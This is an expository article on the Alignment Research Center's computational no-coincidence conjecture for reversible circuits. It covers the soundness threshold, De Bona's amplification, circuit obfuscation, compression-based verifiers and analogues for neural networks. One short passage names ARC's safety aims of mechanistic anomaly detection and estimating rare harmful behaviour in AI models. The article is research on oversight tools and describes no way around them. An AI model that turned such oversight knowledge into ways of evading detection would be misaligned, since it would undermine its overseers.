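Christiano and colleagues contrast proof checkers with heuristic estimators. A proof checker takes a statement and a supposed proof, and gives no verdict on the statement unless the proof is valid. A heuristic estimator takes a statement and any number of arguments, and always gives a best guess at the probability that the statement is true. Later arguments can overturn earlier ones. For a circuit with n idle wires, a good estimator's guess might start at e^(-2ⁿ), rise to 1/e when someone points out the idle wires, and drop to 0 when someone presents a hit.

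Like the estimator, V checks for structure that could produce P, not for a proof of P. But V receives only one advice string, which can leave out any evidence against P.

Christiano and colleagues expect that someone searching for misleading arguments can usually push even an ideal estimator in the wrong direction. Soundness rules this out for V on 99% of random circuits.

They also observe that a proof shows how to change a circuit while preserving the property. In the negating circuit, we could replace every gate that doesn't touch the last wire, and the proof would still work and P would still hold. In a circuit with n idle wires that has P by luck, changing a single gate in the scrambled part could create a hit, yet the advice about the idle wires would be as good as before.

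## The 99 per cent threshold

V can accept every circuit with n idle wires, and every circuit built from a formula, only because the soundness condition allows it to be wrong about some random circuits. For n = 16, ARC's recipe gives about 10^27,907 equally likely circuits, and V may accept up to about 10^27,905 of them.

### What changes at 100%

In its post, the Alignment Research Center claims that changing 99% to 100% would make the conjecture equivalent to NP = coNP. Taken literally, the changed statement is false. Soundness would require V to reject every circuit the recipe can produce, including the circuit that negates every bit. But that circuit has property P, so completeness requires V to accept it.

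ARC must mean 100% of the random circuits that lack P. V would then accept a circuit on some advice if and only if the circuit has P. Such a V exists if NP = coNP, because every circuit with P would then have a certificate that V can check.

Conversely, suppose V makes no mistakes on circuits of ARC's shape, meaning n² layers of n gates. For any Boolean formula F, the circuit that evaluates F on clean scratch wires has P exactly when F is unsatisfiable. We can give this circuit ARC's shape by adding idle wires until there are at least as many layers as gates, putting one gate in each layer, and filling the remaining places with gates that do nothing. Advice that makes V accept the padded circuit certifies that F is unsatisfiable. Unsatisfiability is coNP-complete, so NP would equal coNP.

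### Why ARC believes the weaker statement

ARC does not believe that NP = coNP. Hilton explains that ARC still believes the 99% version because 99% of random objects look random, but not all of them do. In a random string of 10 million bits, the chance that the share of zeros falls outside 49.9% to 50.1% is below one in a billion. The string also almost certainly has no stretch of 3,200 bits that alternates between 0 and 1. But no such statement holds for every string, since a string of 10 million zeros is as likely as any other.

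At 100%, V has to determine whether a circuit has P. At 99%, it only has to spot some feature that sets the circuit apart from random ones and could give it P. Hilton suggests that V could start with the proportions of different gates. For example, 1,344 of the 40,320 three-bit gates are affine, or one in 30. A random circuit with n = 100 has a million gates, and about 33,333 of them are affine, with a standard deviation of 180. If V accepted every circuit with more than 34,000 affine gates, it would accept only about 0.01% of random circuits for this reason. (Hilton writes that V would "reject" circuits with unusual proportions, but completeness means it has to accept them.)

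This check alone would cover all three of ARC's examples when they have ARC's shape. The negating circuit needs only NOT gates and gates that do nothing, which are all affine. In the formula circuit described above, at least 99% of the gates do nothing. A gate that leaves a wire idle acts on only two bits, so it is affine. With 100 idle wires, at least 34 of the 100 gates in each layer are of this kind.

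Other circuits with P have an ordinary mix of gates. For example, the first half of a circuit might be random, while the second half undoes it and then negates the last wire. V would have to detect that the second half undoes the first. If the threshold were 100%, V would also have to distinguish the idle-wire circuits that have P by chance from those that don't have it.

The 99% figure works like the significance level of a statistical test, which limits how often pure chance produces a positive result. It is not the probability that a circuit V accepts has P. If V accepted 1% of random circuits with n = 100, fewer than one in 10²⁷ of the accepted circuits would have P, assuming the pairwise independence bound. The same reading applies to *Theory and AI Alignment*, where Aaronson describes a certificate that shows "with (say) 99% confidence" that a neural network has an unlikely property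 rather than random weights.

### Circuits of other shapes

The soundness condition averages only over ARC's random circuits, which always have exactly n² layers of n gates. V may therefore accept every circuit with n² + 1 layers, or with a gate missing from a layer, without any advice. Its verdict is informative only for circuits with that exact layout of n² layers and n gates per layer.

Padding doesn't get around this. Adding idle wires and gates that do nothing can give a circuit ARC's shape, but V may then accept the circuit because of the padding.

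Using n³ layers instead of n² gives a separate conjecture, and a V that works for one recipe might accept every circuit the other produces. ARC expects the choice of recipe to have little effect on whether the conjecture is true, but that doesn't imply that one V would work for several recipes.

### Counting only the circuits without P

Glauber De Bona, a computer scientist, asked ARC whether the 99% should refer only to random circuits that lack P. V would then have to reject 99% of those circuits, and circuits with P would not count against it.

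In both versions, V must accept every circuit that has P. ARC's version allows V to accept at most 1% of all random circuits, while De Bona's allows it to accept at most 1% of those without P. Any V that meets ARC's requirements also meets De Bona's, because every circuit it rejects lacks P. If a fraction α of random circuits have P, a V that meets De Bona's requirements accepts at most 1% + α of all random circuits, which is close to ARC's limit when α is tiny.

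The two versions differ when α is not small. For n = 1, no V can meet ARC's version, but a V that tries all four inputs can meet De Bona's. If α were exactly 1%, ARC's version would allow no mistakes and would be as strong as NP = coNP. Hilton replied that ARC is happy with either version and finds De Bona's slightly more natural.

### Other thresholds and the length of the advice

When a reader asked why ARC had chosen 99%, Neyman called the figure a "kind-of lazy way" to avoid deciding how the threshold should depend on n, on the length of the advice, or on V's running time. He wanted a statement bold enough that many theoretical computer scientists would think it false, but he didn't want to claim too much.

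He suspects that V could reject all but an exponentially small fraction of random circuits. He also suspects that 99% could be replaced by 1 − ε for any ε > 0, if the advice length or V's running time may grow as ε shrinks, perhaps exponentially in 1/ε. With a smaller ε, V can accept fewer random circuits, so it has to check more carefully whether a circuit's structure could lead to P.

The table shows how many circuits without P different allowances would let V accept when n = 16.

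| Fraction V may wrongly accept | Number of circuits |
|---|---|
| 1% | 10^27,905 |
| 2^(-n), or 0.0015% | 10^27,902 |
| e^(-n²), or 10^(-111) | 10^27,796 |
| 10^(-28,000) | none |

An exponentially small error allowance still permits a vast number of mistakes. The statement becomes NP = coNP only when the allowance is smaller than the probability of drawing any one circuit.

ARC also believes that advice of nearly linear length is enough, and its examples need less than that. With n = 100, specifying a random circuit takes about 28 million bits. A list of 100 idle wires takes 900 bits, since 9 bits can name any of 300 wires. Tracking a negated bit through 10,000 layers takes about 100,000 bits, and a formula is at most as long as the circuit built from it. There is no general argument that nearly linear advice is enough for every circuit with P.

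### De Bona's amplification

Under an extra assumption, *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (De Bona, March 2025) shows how to turn a verifier V₀ that rejects 99% of random circuits without P into one that rejects a fraction 1 − ε of them.

1. Let W₀ be the set of circuits that V₀ wrongly accepts, meaning that they lack P but some advice string makes V₀ accept them. W₀ is in NP, because that advice string and a hit together certify that a circuit belongs to it.
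2. Deciding whether a circuit lacks P is NP-complete, so a polynomial-time algorithm f₀ can convert questions about W₀ into questions about P. It turns any circuit C into a circuit f₀(C) that lacks P exactly when C is in W₀.
3. The new verifier V₁ receives two advice strings. It accepts C if V₀ accepts C with one of them and f₀(C) with the other.

V₁ still accepts every circuit with P. If C has P, it is not in W₀, so f₀(C) has P too. V₀ therefore accepts both C and f₀(C) with suitable advice.

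Suppose V₁ accepts a circuit C that lacks P. Then V₀ accepts C, so C is in W₀ and f₀(C) also lacks P. V₀ accepts f₀(C) as well, so V₁ wrongly accepts C only when V₀ wrongly accepts both C and f₀(C).

If f₀(C) were like a fresh random circuit, this would reduce the error rate from 1% to 0.01%. But an algorithm constructs f₀(C), and V₀ might be wrong about all circuits constructed this way. De Bona therefore adds an assumption he calls Reduction-Regularity. Under this assumption, some fixed δ > 0 works for every NP set L that consists of circuits without P and contains at most 1% of random circuits. For each such L, some polynomial-time reduction f of the same kind as f₀ maps at least a fraction δ of the random circuits in L to circuits outside L.

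With L = W₀, this means that V₀ correctly rejects f₀(C) for at least a fraction δ of its earlier mistakes. The error rate falls to at most 0.01 × (1 − δ). The same procedure then turns V₁ into V₂, with a new set of mistakes and a new reduction, and after m rounds the error rate is at most

0.01 × (1 − δ)ᵐ.

### How many rounds, and at what cost

Suppose δ = 0.1 and the target is ε = 0.0001. Each round removes at least a tenth of the remaining mistakes, so the error rate after m rounds is at most 0.01 × 0.9ᵐ. This bound is 0.000108 after 43 rounds and 0.000097 after 44, so 44 rounds are enough.

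| δ | Rounds needed for ε = 0.0001 |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 459 |
| 0.1 | 44 |
| 0.5 | 7 |
| 0.99 | 1 |

The amount of computation grows much faster than the number of rounds. V₁ runs V₀ twice, V₂ runs it four times, and V₄₄ runs it about 18 trillion times. The circuits also get larger. If each reduction turns a circuit of size s into one of size s^γ, then V₄₄ runs V₀ on one circuit that has gone through 44 reductions and has size s^(γ⁴⁴). The exponent γ⁴⁴ is about 66 for γ = 1.1 and about 18 trillion for γ = 2.

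V₄₄ still counts as a polynomial-time algorithm, because the exponent depends on ε but not on the circuit. De Bona estimates that the running time could grow exponentially in 1/ε, which agrees with Neyman's guess.

Even this may be optimistic, as De Bona acknowledges, because it assumes that γ is the same in every round. The standard reduction of this kind encodes V's whole computation in the new circuit, so a slower V leads to a larger circuit. If V₀ takes s² steps, V₁ then takes about s⁴ steps, V₂ about s¹⁶ and V₃ about s²⁵⁶.

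In the comments below his post, De Bona described a stronger assumption under which each round adds only one more run of V₀. If γ also stayed fixed, the running time would grow only in proportion to log(1/ε). Neyman objected that this would make the conjecture equivalent to NP = coNP, and thinks it unlikely that the two are equivalent in a way that is fairly easy to show. Because there are only exponentially many circuits, log(1/ε) would be polynomial in n even for an ε small enough to exclude every mistake, so V could run in polynomial time and never be wrong. Excluding every mistake would take about 610,000 rounds for n = 16 and δ = 0.1. De Bona replied that a fixed γ was "quite optimistic".

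### Whether Reduction-Regularity is plausible

De Bona considers his assumption reasonable and suggests that experiments might support it. He acknowledges that V₀ could be wrong about f(C) every time it is wrong about C. He answers that f can first turn the question about C into a formula and then turn the formula into a circuit, which would probably remove whatever structure in C misled V₀. Hilton wrote that he did not see why the assumption should be true.

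The intermediate step may remove the structure of C, but it adds its own. V₀ may accept all formula circuits, and if f(C) is one of them, the second test removes no mistakes. One could try to disguise the reduction's output, for example by replacing gates that do nothing with random gates followed by their inverses, but V₀ could accept circuits with that feature too.

A more general version of this objection applies to any reduction that enlarges circuits. Specifying one of ARC's circuits takes b bits, where b depends on n and is about 92,700 for n = 16. Suppose V₀ also accepts a circuit whenever the advice is a program of at most b − 10 bits that prints the circuit within some fixed polynomial number of steps. There are fewer than 2^(b−9) such programs, so this adds less than 0.2% of random circuits to those V₀ accepts.

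A program can print f(C) by storing C and running f on it, which takes the bits of C plus a fixed number of bits for f. If writing out f(C) in full takes enough more bits than writing out C, V₀ accepts f(C), so V₀ is wrong about f(C) whenever it is wrong about C. Reduction-Regularity can hold for this V₀ only if some reduction does not enlarge the circuit, or takes longer to run than V₀ allows. This excludes the usual reductions, including the one through formulas, but doesn't refute the assumption.

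The amplified conjecture could still be true without the assumption. De Bona thinks the stronger statement should lower one's confidence in the original, though he isn't sure by how much. Hilton finds the stronger statement plausible if the resources needed may grow exponentially in 1/ε, so a proof without extra assumptions would not make him much more doubtful.

### Testing several versions of the same circuit

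A simpler way to give V a second test needs no reduction and does not enlarge the circuit. Let A and B be permutations that each map the set of strings ending in n zeros to itself. If we apply A before a circuit C and B after it, the combined circuit has exactly as many hits as C, so it has P exactly when C does. V could run V₀ on several such versions of C, with separate advice for each, and accept only if V₀ accepts them all. Completeness would still hold, because if C has P, so does every version of it.

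The versions must keep ARC's shape, since V₀ may accept any circuit without it. Merging A into the first layer and B into the last ensures this. For instance, if a gate in the first layer acts on three of the first 2n wires, any three-bit gate can go in front of it, and the two together count as one gate. A uniformly random gate stays uniformly random when merged this way, so each version of a random circuit is also one of ARC's random circuits. V₀ wrongly accepts any given version at most 1% of the time. If its mistakes on two versions were independent, two tests would reach an error rate of 0.0001, which took 44 rounds above.

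But the mistakes need not be independent. With n = 100, two versions made in this way share at least 999,800 of their million gates. V could change the shared gates by inserting cancelling pairs of NOT gates between layers and merging each NOT gate into a neighbouring gate. This would leave the number of affine gates the same, because merging a NOT gate into another gate never changes whether that gate is affine. A V₀ that accepts the 0.5% of random circuits with the most affine gates would be wrong about nearly all versions of such a circuit at once.

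This route requires a proof that, for at least a fixed fraction of the random circuits that V₀ wrongly accepts, V₀ rejects at least one version of the circuit on a list that V can compute. The example with affine gates shows that this does not hold for every V₀ that meets the conjecture's requirements. A proof would have to concern a particular V₀, or first show how to remove such unnecessary checks.

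If mistakes on k versions were always independent, the error rate would be 10^(-2k), and about 14,000 versions would eliminate every mistake for n = 16. The number of versions needed would grow polynomially with n, so NP would equal coNP. Unless NP = coNP, for any V₀ and any list of versions that V can compute in polynomial time, V₀ accepts every version on the list for some circuits with hits.

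## Circuits with hidden structure and whether an explanation must exist

Inserting gates that cancel each other changes how a circuit looks but not which permutation it computes, so a circuit with property P still has P afterwards. After enough insertions the whole circuit might look random, and V would still have to accept it. The circuits discussed so far were easier for V because their structure was visible in the list of gates to anyone who knew where to look.

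### Disguising a circuit by local rewriting

An obfuscator is an algorithm that scrambles a program without changing what it computes. In *Towards general-purpose program obfuscation via local mixing*, Canetti, Chamon and colleagues propose one for reversible circuits. It makes many small random changes, each replacing a few gates with others that together compute the same permutation.

They use DES[2] gates, which XOR one bit with a function of two others. Swapping two neighbouring gates doesn't change what the circuit computes unless one of them alters a bit that the other reads. With 300 wires, about 99% of pairs can be swapped. If the obfuscator only replaced short runs of gates with runs of the same length, it would mostly just reorder them, and an attacker could undo this by sorting the gates into a standard order. If it only used longer replacements, the extra gates would sit in small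 clusters that an attacker might find and simplify.

Canetti and colleagues therefore begin with slightly longer replacements, which add redundant gates. They then switch to "kneading", which replaces larger groups of gates with groups of the same size. Kneading is meant to spread the redundancy through the circuit until nobody can efficiently locate it.

A circuit has a great many possible disguises. Each DES[2] gate is its own inverse, so one can lengthen a circuit by inserting pairs of identical gates, and each pair can use any gate. On 64 wires there are about two million different gates, so a circuit of 1,014 gates has at least 10^35,000 equivalents with 12,111 gates. These sizes come from a public challenge in which the developers of Obfustopia, an implementation of this approach, expanded a random circuit from 1,014 gates to 12,111 and offered $10,000 for any equivalent circuit no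 larger than the original. *Breaking the $10,000 iO Bounty* is a first-hand account of solving the challenge.

That attack broke one implementation, and the approach itself has no security proof. Canetti and colleagues call their analysis far from rigorous, and Gheorghiu, Gupte and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Quantum Advantage and Computation via Quantum Circuit Obfuscation*, write that the necessary assumptions have yet to be established for any concrete rewriting rules. But the no-coincidence conjecture has to hold even if the obfuscator is perfect, and other kinds of obfuscator already have security proofs based on fairly well-understood assumptions.

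### Undoing the disguise with advice

A secure obfuscator stops efficient algorithms from finding a circuit's original structure. This does not refute the conjecture, because completeness only requires that suitable advice exist. Whoever disguised the circuit could have kept a record of every change, and that record can serve as advice.

V would start from the disguised circuit and undo the changes one at a time. It would check each change by comparing the old gates with the new ones on every setting of the wires they touch. Four three-bit gates touch at most 12 wires, so there are at most 4,096 settings to check. The record ends at the original circuit, and the rest of the advice describes the structure there.

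If the original circuit negates one of its last n wires and does nothing else to it, the whole record proves that the disguised circuit has P. If the original leaves its first n wires idle or evaluates a formula, V can accept it for the reasons given earlier, even without a proof of P.

V can accept disguised versions of these circuits without accepting too many random ones. Rewriting a circuit preserves its permutation, so disguised versions of both kinds of circuit still leave the first n bits unchanged on every input. One layer of ARC's random circuit makes the output on any single input uniformly random, so the chance that a random circuit leaves the first n bits of even one given input unchanged is only 2^(-n), or about 0.0015% for n = 16.

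The record of rewriting steps may be much longer than the circuit. The Obfustopia challenge used roughly 250,000 steps to produce a circuit of 12,111 gates. A record that long is compatible with the conjecture, which allows advice of any polynomial length. ARC's guess that nearly linear length is enough would require shorter advice to exist.

### Equivalent circuits with no short path between them

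Undoing the disguise requires a path of small changes from the disguised circuit to a recognisable one. Canetti and colleagues point out that such paths cannot always have polynomial length unless NP = coNP. A path that short would certify that the two circuits are equivalent, and deciding equivalence of reversible circuits is coNP-complete.

Jordan cites a theorem that a finite set of local rules can turn any circuit of Toffoli gates into any equivalent one. He concludes that, unless NP = coNP, the number of steps must grow faster than any polynomial for some pairs of equivalent circuits.

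The hard case for V is a circuit that has P because it is equivalent to a structured circuit, but has no short path to that circuit and no other feature V could detect. Efficient rewriting cannot produce such a circuit, because the rewriting steps would form a short path. One could try to find one by chance, for example by sampling uniformly from all circuits of some large size that negate every bit.

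Canetti and colleagues make a related assumption, called split-circuit pseudorandomness. Intuitively, if a circuit is long enough and is drawn uniformly from all circuits of its length that compute a given permutation, no efficient algorithm can learn anything from its shorter segments about how a simpler circuit would compute that permutation. *How to Encrypt with Random Reversible Circuits* (Canetti, Luo and Zhang, 2026) uses the same assumption to suggest a new route to public-key encryption. But nobody knows how to draw a circuit uniformly from this set efficiently, so there need not be any record of how the circuit was made.

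A reader of ARC's post raised an even more general case, in which a circuit is drawn uniformly from all those with property P. The reader asked why there should be a short heuristic argument that this particular circuit has P.

### A verifier that looks for compression

Mike Winer of the Alignment Research Center wrote in 2026 that the organisation's best current guess is to communicate structure through some form of compression. His example is AlphaZero, a neural network that learned board games by playing against itself. A short program containing the rules, the learning algorithm and a random seed could reproduce the whole network, but would take a long time to run. Winer suggests that the advice might consist of this program and a series of longer, faster ones.

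For circuits, this suggests the following candidate for V, which is a worked example and not a proposal by ARC.

Let N be the number of circuits ARC's recipe can produce for a given n. Specifying one takes log₂N bits, about 92,700 for n = 16. V treats the advice as a program in some fixed programming language.

1. V rejects if the program is longer than log₂N − 8 bits.
2. Otherwise, V runs it for a number of steps equal to some fixed power of the number of gates in C.
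3. V accepts if the program has printed exactly C by then.

V can accept circuits of any other shape without advice, because soundness applies only to circuits from ARC's recipe.

Soundness follows by counting programs, as in the objection to Reduction-Regularity. Fewer than N/128 programs are short enough, and each prints at most one circuit, so V accepts less than 0.8% of random circuits. This needs no assumption about pseudorandomness, and it holds whatever the time limit is. (A saving of seven bits would only give a bound of 1.6%, which is too high.)

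The table shows how much some circuits with P could save when n = 16, before counting the program's own instructions.

| Circuit | Why it is easier to describe | Bits saved |
|---|---|---|
| One negated wire that nothing else affects | One gate in each layer has 1/35 of the usual choices | 1,313 |
| One idle wire | One gate in each layer has 1/1,680 of the usual choices | 2,743 |
| Second half undoes the first, then negates the last wire | The first half determines the second | about 46,000 |
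| Formula circuit | Each gate is one of 13 | about 47,500 |

The instructions have a fixed length, while each of these savings grows at least in proportion to n², so V can accept all of these circuits when n is large.

The programs in the table show that the circuit is unusual, but they contain no argument that it lacks hits. V would also accept a circuit that repeats one gate everywhere, whether or not it has P. If this V met both requirements, the conjecture would be true, but the advice would not necessarily explain why a circuit has P.

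### What the time limit adds

Without the time limit, V could accept every large circuit with P just because such circuits are rare. A program could go through all N circuits in order, test each on all 2²ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros, and print the i-th one that has P.

The program has to contain the number i. If at most 2 × 2^(-n) of random circuits have P, as the pairwise independence bound implies, then i needs about n − 1 fewer bits than log₂N. The rest of the program has a fixed length, apart from roughly 2 log₂n bits to specify n. If the fixed part takes 1,000 bits, the program is short enough for every n above about 1,050. V could test smaller circuits on every input, which would be hopeless in practice but takes a bounded number of steps. (For ARC's own layers, the upper bound is proven only with slightly more than n² of them.)

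But this program is far too slow. For n = 16, it might have to go through 10^27,907 circuits and run each on about four billion inputs. Because circuits with P are rare, each has a short description, but a program may not be able to print the circuit quickly from that description. For this V, it remains open whether every large circuit with P can be printed within a fixed polynomial time limit by a program at least eight bits shorter than the circuit's standard description.

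Rewritten circuits show why this is not obvious. If the obfuscator took its random choices from a short seed, a program could store the original circuit and the seed, then repeat the rewriting. If the choices were truly random, storing them could take more space than storing the rewritten circuit. Writing down 12,111 gates on 64 wires takes about 250,000 bits, but 250,000 rewriting steps use well over a million random bits. There may be no fast program short enough for V, in which case V would need to accept records of rewriting as a separate kind of advice.

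V could not accept every circuit that rewriting turns into a compressible one. In a random circuit with n = 1,000, gates in successive layers act on the same three wires in about 222 places. Rewriting can merge each such pair into one gate and put a do-nothing gate in the other position. This saves about 3,400 bits in total, and the saving grows with n, so V would accept nearly all large random circuits. The record has to end at something that rewriting cannot create, such as n bits that the permutation never changes.

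### ARC's experiments with small circuits

ARC answered the reader's question about randomly drawn circuits with P by saying that it had generated small circuits in the way the reader suggested, and that their structure made it obvious at a glance why they had P. ARC acknowledged that this might not hold for larger circuits. It has not published the experiment, and it did not give the circuits' sizes or say how it drew them.

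The reader asked about circuits with n layers, and the depth matters a great deal. A simple structural reason for P is that one of the last n bits passes through every gate unmixed and comes out negated on one of the last n wires. With L layers, this happens with probability at least (1/6) × (3/35)^L. The table compares this bound with the chance that a random permutation has P.

| n | Layers | Chance of P by luck | Chance of a negated bit, at least |
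|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 1 in 9,550 | 1 in 9,530 |
| 3 | 9 | 1 in 9,550 | 1 in 24 billion |
| 4 | 4 | 1 in 26 million | 1 in 111,000 |
| 4 | 16 | 1 in 26 million | 1 in 7 × 10¹⁷ |

With four layers and n = 4, a circuit is more than 200 times as likely to have P because of the negated bit as by luck. The random-permutation model is crude for such shallow circuits, but ARC's result is roughly what this estimate predicts, whether or not the conjecture is true. With 16 layers, most circuits with P would probably have it by luck, with no structure to explain it.

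From n = 7 onwards, a random circuit is more likely to have P because of a negated bit than by luck, even with n² layers. But for n = 7 the lower bound on the probability of a negated bit is only about one in 10⁵³, so nobody could find examples by testing random circuits. The experiment therefore gives little evidence about large, deep circuits. For those, ARC relies mainly on the estimate that no circuit of that size would have P by luck.

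### Very long proofs

Another reader of the post argued that the general no-coincidence principle is almost certainly false. The reader wrote that some mathematical patterns hold for a very large number of cases before they break, that some truths have only astronomically long proofs, and that it would be an enormous coincidence if the two never occurred together.

The reader gave Skewes's number as an example of a pattern that breaks late. A standard formula overestimates the number of primes below x for every x anyone has checked, but mathematicians have proved that it underestimates the number for some larger x. Skewes's number is a huge upper bound on where this first happens. For long proofs, the reader cited Gödel's speed-up theorem, which implies that any reasonable system of axioms has theorems whose shortest proofs are enormously long but which have short proofs once a further axiom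 is added.

ARC replied that a reason need not be a proof. For example, primes that leave remainder 3 when divided by 4 are, in a certain sense, more common than primes that leave remainder 1. Mathematicians understand heuristically why this is, but they can prove it only by assuming strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis. ARC recommended a paper by John Conway on the difference between proofs and heuristic arguments. Conway calls a statement "probvious" if it has a convincing heuristic argument.

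The formula circuit is an example of how this reply applies to V. One can write a formula F whose variables encode a candidate proof, up to a given length, of a contradiction from some axioms. F is true exactly when that proof is valid. If the axioms are consistent, F is unsatisfiable and its circuit has P. Proving that F is unsatisfiable from weaker axioms might take an extremely long proof, but V doesn't need one, because it can accept the circuit once the advice identifies the formula that the circuit evaluates.

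The reader still objected that any system of heuristic arguments would have blind spots, just as Gödel showed for systems of proof. That may be true, but a blind spot refutes the conjecture only if it contains circuits with P that V cannot distinguish from random ones. The reader did not describe any such circuits.

### Truths without explanations

The same reader also appealed to Stephen Wolfram's idea of computational irreducibility, that for many simple systems there is no quicker way to find out what they do than to run them. The reader's example is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that all update by a fixed rule. If one with a 15,000-bit description is still running after 15,000 steps, there may be nothing more to explain. In the reader's view, most mathematical truths are like this, and mathematicians overlook it because they study the unusually well-behaved ones.

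Hilton replied that the principle should depend on how complex a statement is, not on mathematicians' taste. A long description gives many chances to pick out something unusual. Nobody should be surprised that some automata run for a long time, and the principle does not imply that there is a reason when one of them does.

Specifying one of ARC's circuits with n = 100 takes about 28 million bits, while the random-permutation model gives P a probability of about one in 2^(1.8 × 10³⁰). There are therefore far too few circuits for careful selection among them to account for a coincidence that unlikely.

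This reply shows that a large circuit with P must depart from the random-permutation model, but not that short advice can always describe the departure. A circuit might avoid hits because of a global pattern that is too irregular to describe briefly and that V could not check in polynomial time. ARC has no argument against this beyond its general expectation that surprising facts have reasons. Nobody has found such a circuit, but recognising one would be hard, because it would require showing both that the circuit has P and that no short advice works.

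### Doubts among computer scientists

De Bona is inclined to think that the conjecture is false. His amplification argument is one reason for doubt, though it depends on Reduction-Regularity.

Neyman reports that many theoretical computer scientists also think the conjecture is false. He did his doctorate in Columbia University's theory group and has discussed the conjecture with a few professors. He gives no numbers and doesn't report the skeptics' arguments, so it is hard to know how much weight to give their view. Some of them may doubt the conjecture because it resembles NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists reject.

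ARC also rejects NP = coNP. It writes that it believes the conjecture because of the intuition behind Gowers's principle, which is not the usual kind of reason for believing a statement in complexity theory. A theorist who doesn't share that intuition would have little reason to accept the conjecture.

Winer acknowledges that ARC has little to show so far. He thinks that good toy examples in simple models of computation would help a lot, and that continued failure to find them would be "a huge red flag".

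### Why a refutation would be hard

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a proof or a refutation of the conjecture. A refutation would settle one of the main open problems in complexity theory by proving that NP ≠ coNP. If NP = coNP, the conjecture is true, because V could check a certificate for each circuit with property P and accept only those circuits, which are rare enough for soundness. As De Bona notes, a refutation would also show that P ≠ NP (where P is the class of problems that algorithms can solve in polynomial time, not the property).

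A commenter on ARC's post pointed out a problem with the obvious way to refute the conjecture, which is to exhibit an infinite family of circuits that have P but no short advice. To show that the family is a counterexample, one has to prove that its members have P, and that proof could serve as advice.

V can include a checker for ordinary mathematical proofs. This doesn't weaken soundness, because a valid proof makes V accept only circuits that have P. Suppose someone proves that every circuit in a family has P, and an efficient algorithm constructs the family's circuit for each n. The advice for any member can then consist of that one proof, the algorithm and n. V checks the proof, runs the algorithm and confirms that it produces the given circuit. The proof has a fixed length, so its size becomes negligible as the circuits grow.

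ARC agreed, but added that this rules out only constructive refutations. Someone might prove that every V fails on some circuit without saying which circuit. The argument might also fail for a family that no efficient algorithm can construct, because V could not quickly check that a given circuit belongs to it.

### Why a proof may not exist

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) does not expect a proof either. If the conjecture is true, ARC thinks it is probably independent of ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, meaning those axioms neither prove nor refute it. A proof of completeness would have to show that no large circuit has P purely by chance, without any structure that V could recognise. Under the random-permutation model, such a circuit is extremely unlikely once n reaches 16, but a small expected number of them does not prove that none exist.

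Suppose V is fixed, along with a limit on the length of the advice and the size from which V must reject 99% of random circuits. If ZFC neither proves nor refutes the claim that V works, then V must work. If V failed, either it would reject every permitted string for some circuit with P, or it would accept more than 1% of random circuits at some size where it must reject 99%. A finite computation could confirm either failure, and ZFC can prove the result of any finite computation, so ZFC would refute the claim.

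The same reasoning doesn't apply to the conjecture as a whole, because the conjecture allows V to be any algorithm. Each candidate might fail on some circuit, and a finite computation could expose that failure, without there being a single proof that they all fail.

ARC still considers it realistic to find a specific V that probably meets both requirements, even if nobody can ever prove that it does. A single counterexample circuit could show that such a V fails. For the compression verifier with a fixed time limit, the counterexample would be a circuit of ARC's shape that has P but that no short enough program can print in time.

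## The same conjecture stated for neural networks

A neural network consists of layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies the previous layer's values by numbers called weights, adds up the results, and applies a fixed activation function to the sum. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, which measures how badly the network predicts its training data.

The surprising property of a trained network, according to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), is that its loss is far lower than that of a network with random weights. ARC wants to explain this from the weights, just as the advice for a circuit should explain property P from the gates. The explanation has to cover the whole network, so ARC cannot rely on convenient assumptions about how networks store information.

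Humans don't need to be able to understand the explanation. ARC doesn't think it is safe to assume that people will understand the structures that matter for safety, so it wants explanations that an algorithm can use. In 2025 it wanted to use them to detect when a network produces a normal-looking output by an unusual mechanism (mechanistic anomaly detection) and to estimate the risk of harmful behaviour too rare to show up in tests.

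The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) best guess was that such an explanation would be a statistical model of the values inside the network. A reader asked whether saying that a network had memorised a compressed version of its data would count as an explanation. ARC replied that if a network has learned that "Obama" usually follows "Barack", the explanation will include that fact as part of the reason for the low loss.

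### A sketch for transformers

Another reader argued that ARC should show that its abstract conjecture implies the result it wants about networks, and sketched a version for transformers, the kind of network behind most language models. In this version, a computable process generates random text that is noticeably more predictable than uniformly random text. The property is low average loss when predicting this text. V must accept every transformer with the property when given suitable advice, and must reject 99% of transformers whatever the advice.

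The sketch doesn't specify how low the loss must be or whether V is given the process. It also doesn't specify how to sample a random transformer, so "99% of transformers" has no definite meaning.

The reader pointed out that V cannot ignore the advice and test the transformer on a few fixed texts, because a transformer with low average loss might do badly on those. The advice can instead be a text on which the transformer has low loss. Suppose the transformer chooses among 50,000 words at each step, so uniform guessing gives a loss of ln 50,000, or about 10.8, per word. Let "low" mean an average below 5. Any transformer with low average loss then has a loss below 5 on at least one text. V runs the transformer on that text and checks the loss.

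When the final weights of random transformers are small, they give every word roughly the same probability, so their loss is close to 10.8 on every text and no advice works. The sketch is then true for an uninteresting reason. As with an excess of triangles, an example is enough to distinguish the structured case from the random one. A closer analogue of property P would be a claim that a network never produces a certain kind of output.

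### When random networks have nearly independent outputs

Dunbar and Aaronson proposed a neural-network version of the conjecture in October 2025. They first looked for random networks that behave like random functions, for the same reason that ARC had moved from ordinary circuits to reversible ones. They found that wide random networks have nearly independent outputs exactly when the activation function is nonlinear and has a mean of zero over inputs drawn from a standard normal distribution.

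Tanh, an S-shaped curve between −1 and 1, has zero mean because its positive and negative values cancel. ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, has a mean of about 0.4. Subtracting this mean from ReLU's output would satisfy the condition.

To see why the mean matters, run a network on two inputs and let k be the correlation between the two sums that a neuron computes. In a very wide network, with weights scaled so that the sums have variance 1, the correlation in the next layer is

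C(k) = E[σ(z₁)σ(z₂)] / E[σ(z)²].

Here σ is the activation function, E denotes an average, and z₁ and z₂ are standard normal variables with correlation k. If k = 0, the two variables are independent and the formula becomes E[σ(z)]²/E[σ(z)²], which is zero only if E[σ(z)] = 0. Uncorrelated inputs therefore remain uncorrelated with tanh, but with ReLU their correlation rises to 1/π, or about 0.32, after one layer.

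Inputs that start out correlated must also separate. Dunbar and Aaronson show that C can be written as a power series in k with no negative coefficients, so for a nonlinear activation function such as tanh, the graph of C curves upwards between 0 and 1. The graph passes through (0, 0) and (1, 1), so it lies below the diagonal between them, and each layer reduces the correlation. A linear activation function with zero mean would leave the correlation unchanged, so the theorem requires a nonlinear one.

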